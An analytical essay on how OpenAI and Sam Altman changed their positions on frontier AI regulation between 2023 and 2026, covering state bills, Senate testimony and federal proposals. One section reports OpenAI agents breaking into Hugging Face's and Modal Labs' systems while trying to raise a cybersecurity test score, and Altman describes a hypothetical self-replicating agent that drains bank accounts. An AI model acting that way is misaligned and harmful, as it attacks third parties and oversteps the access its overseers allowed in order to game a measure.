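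In both London and the Senate, Altman had defended light rules for weaker models as a way to protect small companies and open-source projects. This is a good reason to have a threshold, but not to set it above GPT-4. A threshold just below GPT-4 would have spared most small developers while covering OpenAI's best model. Altman could have replied that many start-ups built their products on GPT-4, so heavy rules for it would affect them indirectly. He had described those businesses to Senator Cory Booker, but he did not use them to defend the exemption.

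## How OpenAI's position and its models changed from 2024 to 2026

In Tel Aviv in 2023, Altman opposed heavy regulation of current models but said he wanted oversight of stronger ones. Lawmakers soon proposed rules for stronger models, and OpenAI opposed a prominent California bill in 2024. At a Senate hearing in 2025, Altman asked for much less regulation than he had in 2023. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI pressed Congress for binding rules but did not renew its call for licences.

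### SB 1047 and the question of state law

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of frontier models to write safety protocols against critical harms, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. The state's attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the developers. The bill did not cover ordinary AI products. It also did not require a licence, so it was less strict on frontier developers than what Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

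OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024 that he supported the aim of safe development but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that federal agencies had the expertise on weapons and that a single national framework would help the United States stay ahead of China. He also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He accepted state rules on matters such as biased hiring and deepfakes.

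Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing the protocols. He did not argue that the protocols were unreasonable.

The letter is consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, since he had proposed a federal licensing agency. But Congress had not created one, and the AI safety bill that Kwon said OpenAI had endorsed would only have given the existing US AI Safety Institute congressional backing. Without SB 1047, frontier developers would face little beyond their own voluntary commitments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

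In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for federal law to override state AI laws, again citing China. Overriding state law is standard practice, as The Verge pointed out, but there were effectively no federal AI laws to replace the state ones. Congress had failed to pass even a bill against unauthorised AI replicas of people, and Trump had rolled back President Biden's executive order on AI. The override could also have affected much more than frontier models, because many state AI laws deal with everyday products.

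### Altman's return to the Senate in May 2025

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, at a hearing about competition with China. He told Senator Ted Cruz that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time", and that keeping it would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* She noticed no references to AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023.

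His comment on checks before release was harsher. According to a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman thought it would be "disastrous" to make AI companies vet a system before release. Only "disastrous" is Altman's word, and the summary's "vet" could mean that a company must test its own model or that a government must approve it. Mowshowitz took it the first way and asked whether OpenAI planned not to vet its systems. The second meaning is more likely, because a year later Altman was lobbying for government testing and against government approval.

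According to the same summary, Altman responded to a milder idea, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards. "I don't think we need it," he said. "It can be helpful."

According to the summary, the vetting proposals applied to AI developers in general. Altman had never wanted approval for every model, so rejecting the proposals did not strictly contradict his 2023 position. But in 2023, whenever he proposed an exemption, he also called for strict rules on the most capable models. He does not do so in either account of the 2025 hearing.

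Altman still believed in a threshold. That October, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether it should be legal to release an AI agent that nobody owned or could trace. Altman called it "a question of thresholds". He thought most systems needed no oversight, but said "maybe that one needs some oversight" about an agent likely to copy itself across the internet and empty bank accounts. In 2023 he had told the Senate that a model must be tested for self-replication before release. His answer to Cowen was an offhand one at a conference, but he was demanding much less than he had in 2023, even though the system he described was more alarming.

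### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

OpenAI accepted more regulation in Europe. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires nearly all developers of general-purpose models to document their models and respect copyright. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can show they comply.

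OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Its 2026 proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, lists American companies' signatures as an example of international coordination. Signing is weak evidence that OpenAI likes the duties, because they apply whether or not it signs. But OpenAI did stay in Europe, after Altman had said in 2023 that it would stop operating there if it could not comply.

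### The proposals of 2026

In February 2026 Altman again called regulation urgent. He said at a summit in New Delhi that he expected AI to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (Hersey, 2026, *Urgent need for AI regulation as global society is put to test*). He had made the same comparison in Tel Aviv, when he thought the world might face superintelligence within a decade. He now put it only a couple of years away.

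On 6 April OpenAI's global affairs team published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page paper on how society might adapt to superintelligence. It covered public wealth funds, shorter working weeks, and some ideas on auditing and incident reporting. Most of it concerned the economy, so it was not a proposal to regulate models.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought changes this large would never happen on their own. Goldman reported that he called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He wanted the industry to put its political money and lobbying skill behind such an agenda instead. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard all of it in the Senate's AI forums of 2023 and 2024. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, took the paper more seriously, but warned that OpenAI would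 be working under constraints "it has largely helped define".

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, made the most concrete complaint. He liked the ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety and transparency duties on frontier developers. Calvin said OpenAI was now endorsing the same policies that the committee attacked politicians for supporting. He also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, California's later transparency law for frontier models, while legislators were debating it.

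Two months later, on 2 June, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for which "nihilism" is too strong a word. It asked Congress to make large frontier developers hire outside auditors every year, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and face penalties if they failed to comply. The most capable models would also have to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. Congress would override state laws on the same frontier risks but leave states free to legislate on matters such as protecting children.

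CAISI could recommend changes to a model, but it would have no power "to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In 2023, Altman had asked for an agency that could refuse or revoke a licence, and for tests that a model had to pass. Under the 2026 scheme, a model could do badly in its evaluation and still be released, as long as the developer published the findings and explained what it had done about them.

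The Institute for Security and Technology's line-by-line critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup*, singles out this limit and contrasts it with another framework under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. OpenAI defended the limit by arguing that CAISI was still a young institution and that the country needed several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". CAISI's inexperience is a good reason to delay giving it a veto but a weaker reason to rule one out, especially since OpenAI wanted even the evaluations to wait until CAISI had enough staff and expertise.

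Altman made the same case in person that week. He was urging members of Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release and to fund more testing by the Commerce Department, according to people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing, not to require model approvals* (Stanciuc, 2026). President Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test models for up to 30 days before full release.

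### After the Hugging Face breach

The debate changed in July 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He told a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

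Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that on 29 July, during a visit to Congress, Altman said he supported legislation to slow AI development. In Tel Aviv he had called it a mistake "to try to slow down the incredible innovation". But around the same time as the Congress visit, he said he disagreed with the push by Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, for more government regulation, and criticised people who would trade "a lot of liberty for safety", SiliconANGLE reported.

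In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026), which Newsom had signed the previous September. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) proposed that the rules cover only the "handful" of well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems, and leave out start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. Lehane also asked for a duty to notify any organisation whose security a model had breached during development or testing, as had happened in July.

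Lehane reversed much of the position in the 2024 letter on SB 1047. Kwon had wanted states to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government, but Lehane urged them to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted. He backed four more California bills, on independent safety assessment, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and he said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Only some of these measures were frontier regulation, since the chatbot bill applied to products used by children and teenagers, however advanced the underlying model.

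Within a week OpenAI also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies' models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) describes this as the company's first support for such a federal mandate. It was the first such bill OpenAI had backed, but the company had proposed compulsory audits in June, and Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits in 2023. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also the company most supportive of separate bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

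Altman welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" in a post on X on 14 September. He added that OpenAI would act without waiting for legislation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI*. By then, OpenAI was writing a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly. Its older procedures had concentrated on finished models.

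In their posts, neither Lehane nor Altman proposed giving a public authority the power to stop a release. Lehane still pointed Congress to the June proposal, which rules that power out. He wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, which could lead to such a power, but he promised only that OpenAI itself would halt an unsafe system.

### The models of 2026 and the thresholds of 2023

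The two abilities Altman had named to Senator Ossoff in 2023 were persuasion and help with creating novel biological agents. He didn't say how capable a model had to be at either, so nobody can show exactly when one met his standard. His and OpenAI's statements about later models still give some idea of how much the models had improved.

Altman was still worried about persuasion in October 2025. According to the introduction to his Conversations with Tyler interview, he was more troubled by AI persuading people by accident than by a deliberate takeover. His concern does not show that any model had passed a particular level of capability.

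In its June 2026 proposal, OpenAI wrote that increasingly capable systems were beginning to show abilities that raised concerns about biological misuse, and it wanted compulsory evaluations to cover that risk. One of the bills Lehane endorsed would require DNA synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards, to guard against AI-enabled biological threats. OpenAI was therefore treating this risk as a reason to legislate now.

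The change is easiest to see in cyberattacks, which Altman did not mention to Ossoff. Astra, which OpenAI was close to releasing in early September 2026, was the first model it placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability. That level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The break-ins that July had already involved real companies, not a simulation.

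Altman had also told Senator Hirono that licensing was meant for when AI approached AGI. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but that AI systems were not yet improving themselves without people.

Quoting the Tel Aviv remark as if it were about the models of 2026 is therefore misleading. "The systems of today" meant GPT-4 and its rivals, and "right now" meant June 2023. Someone who writes in December 2026 that Altman thinks it would be a mistake to regulate current models is applying his words to much more powerful systems, of the kind he said he wanted oversight for.

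The remark also does not show that Altman wants licences for models like Astra, because in June 2026 he was lobbying against compulsory approval. His old exemption still holds for weaker systems. A model no better than GPT-4 would be far from the frontier in 2026, and Lehane's proposal would exempt its developer unless the company was also building a far stronger one.

### Commercial interest and changed circumstances

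Commercial interest explains why OpenAI still held throughout 2026 that the developer should decide when to release a model. Waiting for a licence could delay a product for months while rivals sold theirs, whereas an audit or an evaluation with a deadline costs a large company relatively little. OpenAI had much at stake by then. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Brockman's donations also paid for opposition to a sponsor of frontier AI regulation.

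The company's support for binding rules is compatible with this explanation. Lehane wrote that widespread adoption of AI required strong safeguards, which is a business reason as well as a safety one. One expert told Fortune that preventing harm may have been part of why OpenAI asked California for more rules. But rules that bind only a few rich laboratories would be an odd way to hold back small competitors, and they also bind OpenAI.

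In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI most often cited competition with China as its reason for resisting rules. The rivalry was real, and the committee Altman addressed in 2025 had called its hearing to discuss it. But he had already warned the Senate about China in May 2023, at the same hearing where he asked for licences, so the rivalry alone cannot explain why he stopped asking for them. A change in senators' attitudes probably contributed. They had pressed him to accept regulation in 2023, but Goldman found them friendly and deferential two years later.

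The models' capabilities, and the July breach in particular, better explain the change in 2026. In early June, Altman was lobbying against compulsory approval. By the end of July, after the breach came to light, he was supporting legislation to slow development. Lehane said OpenAI endorsed bills it had previously passed over because capabilities had jumped. Neither competition from China nor OpenAI's interest in selling its models had lessened in those weeks. But the breach also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to look responsible, so the timing doesn't show how much of the change came from conviction. Support for a law that let the government block an OpenAI release would be much stronger evidence, because Altman asked for the government to have that power in 2023 and lobbied against it in 2026.
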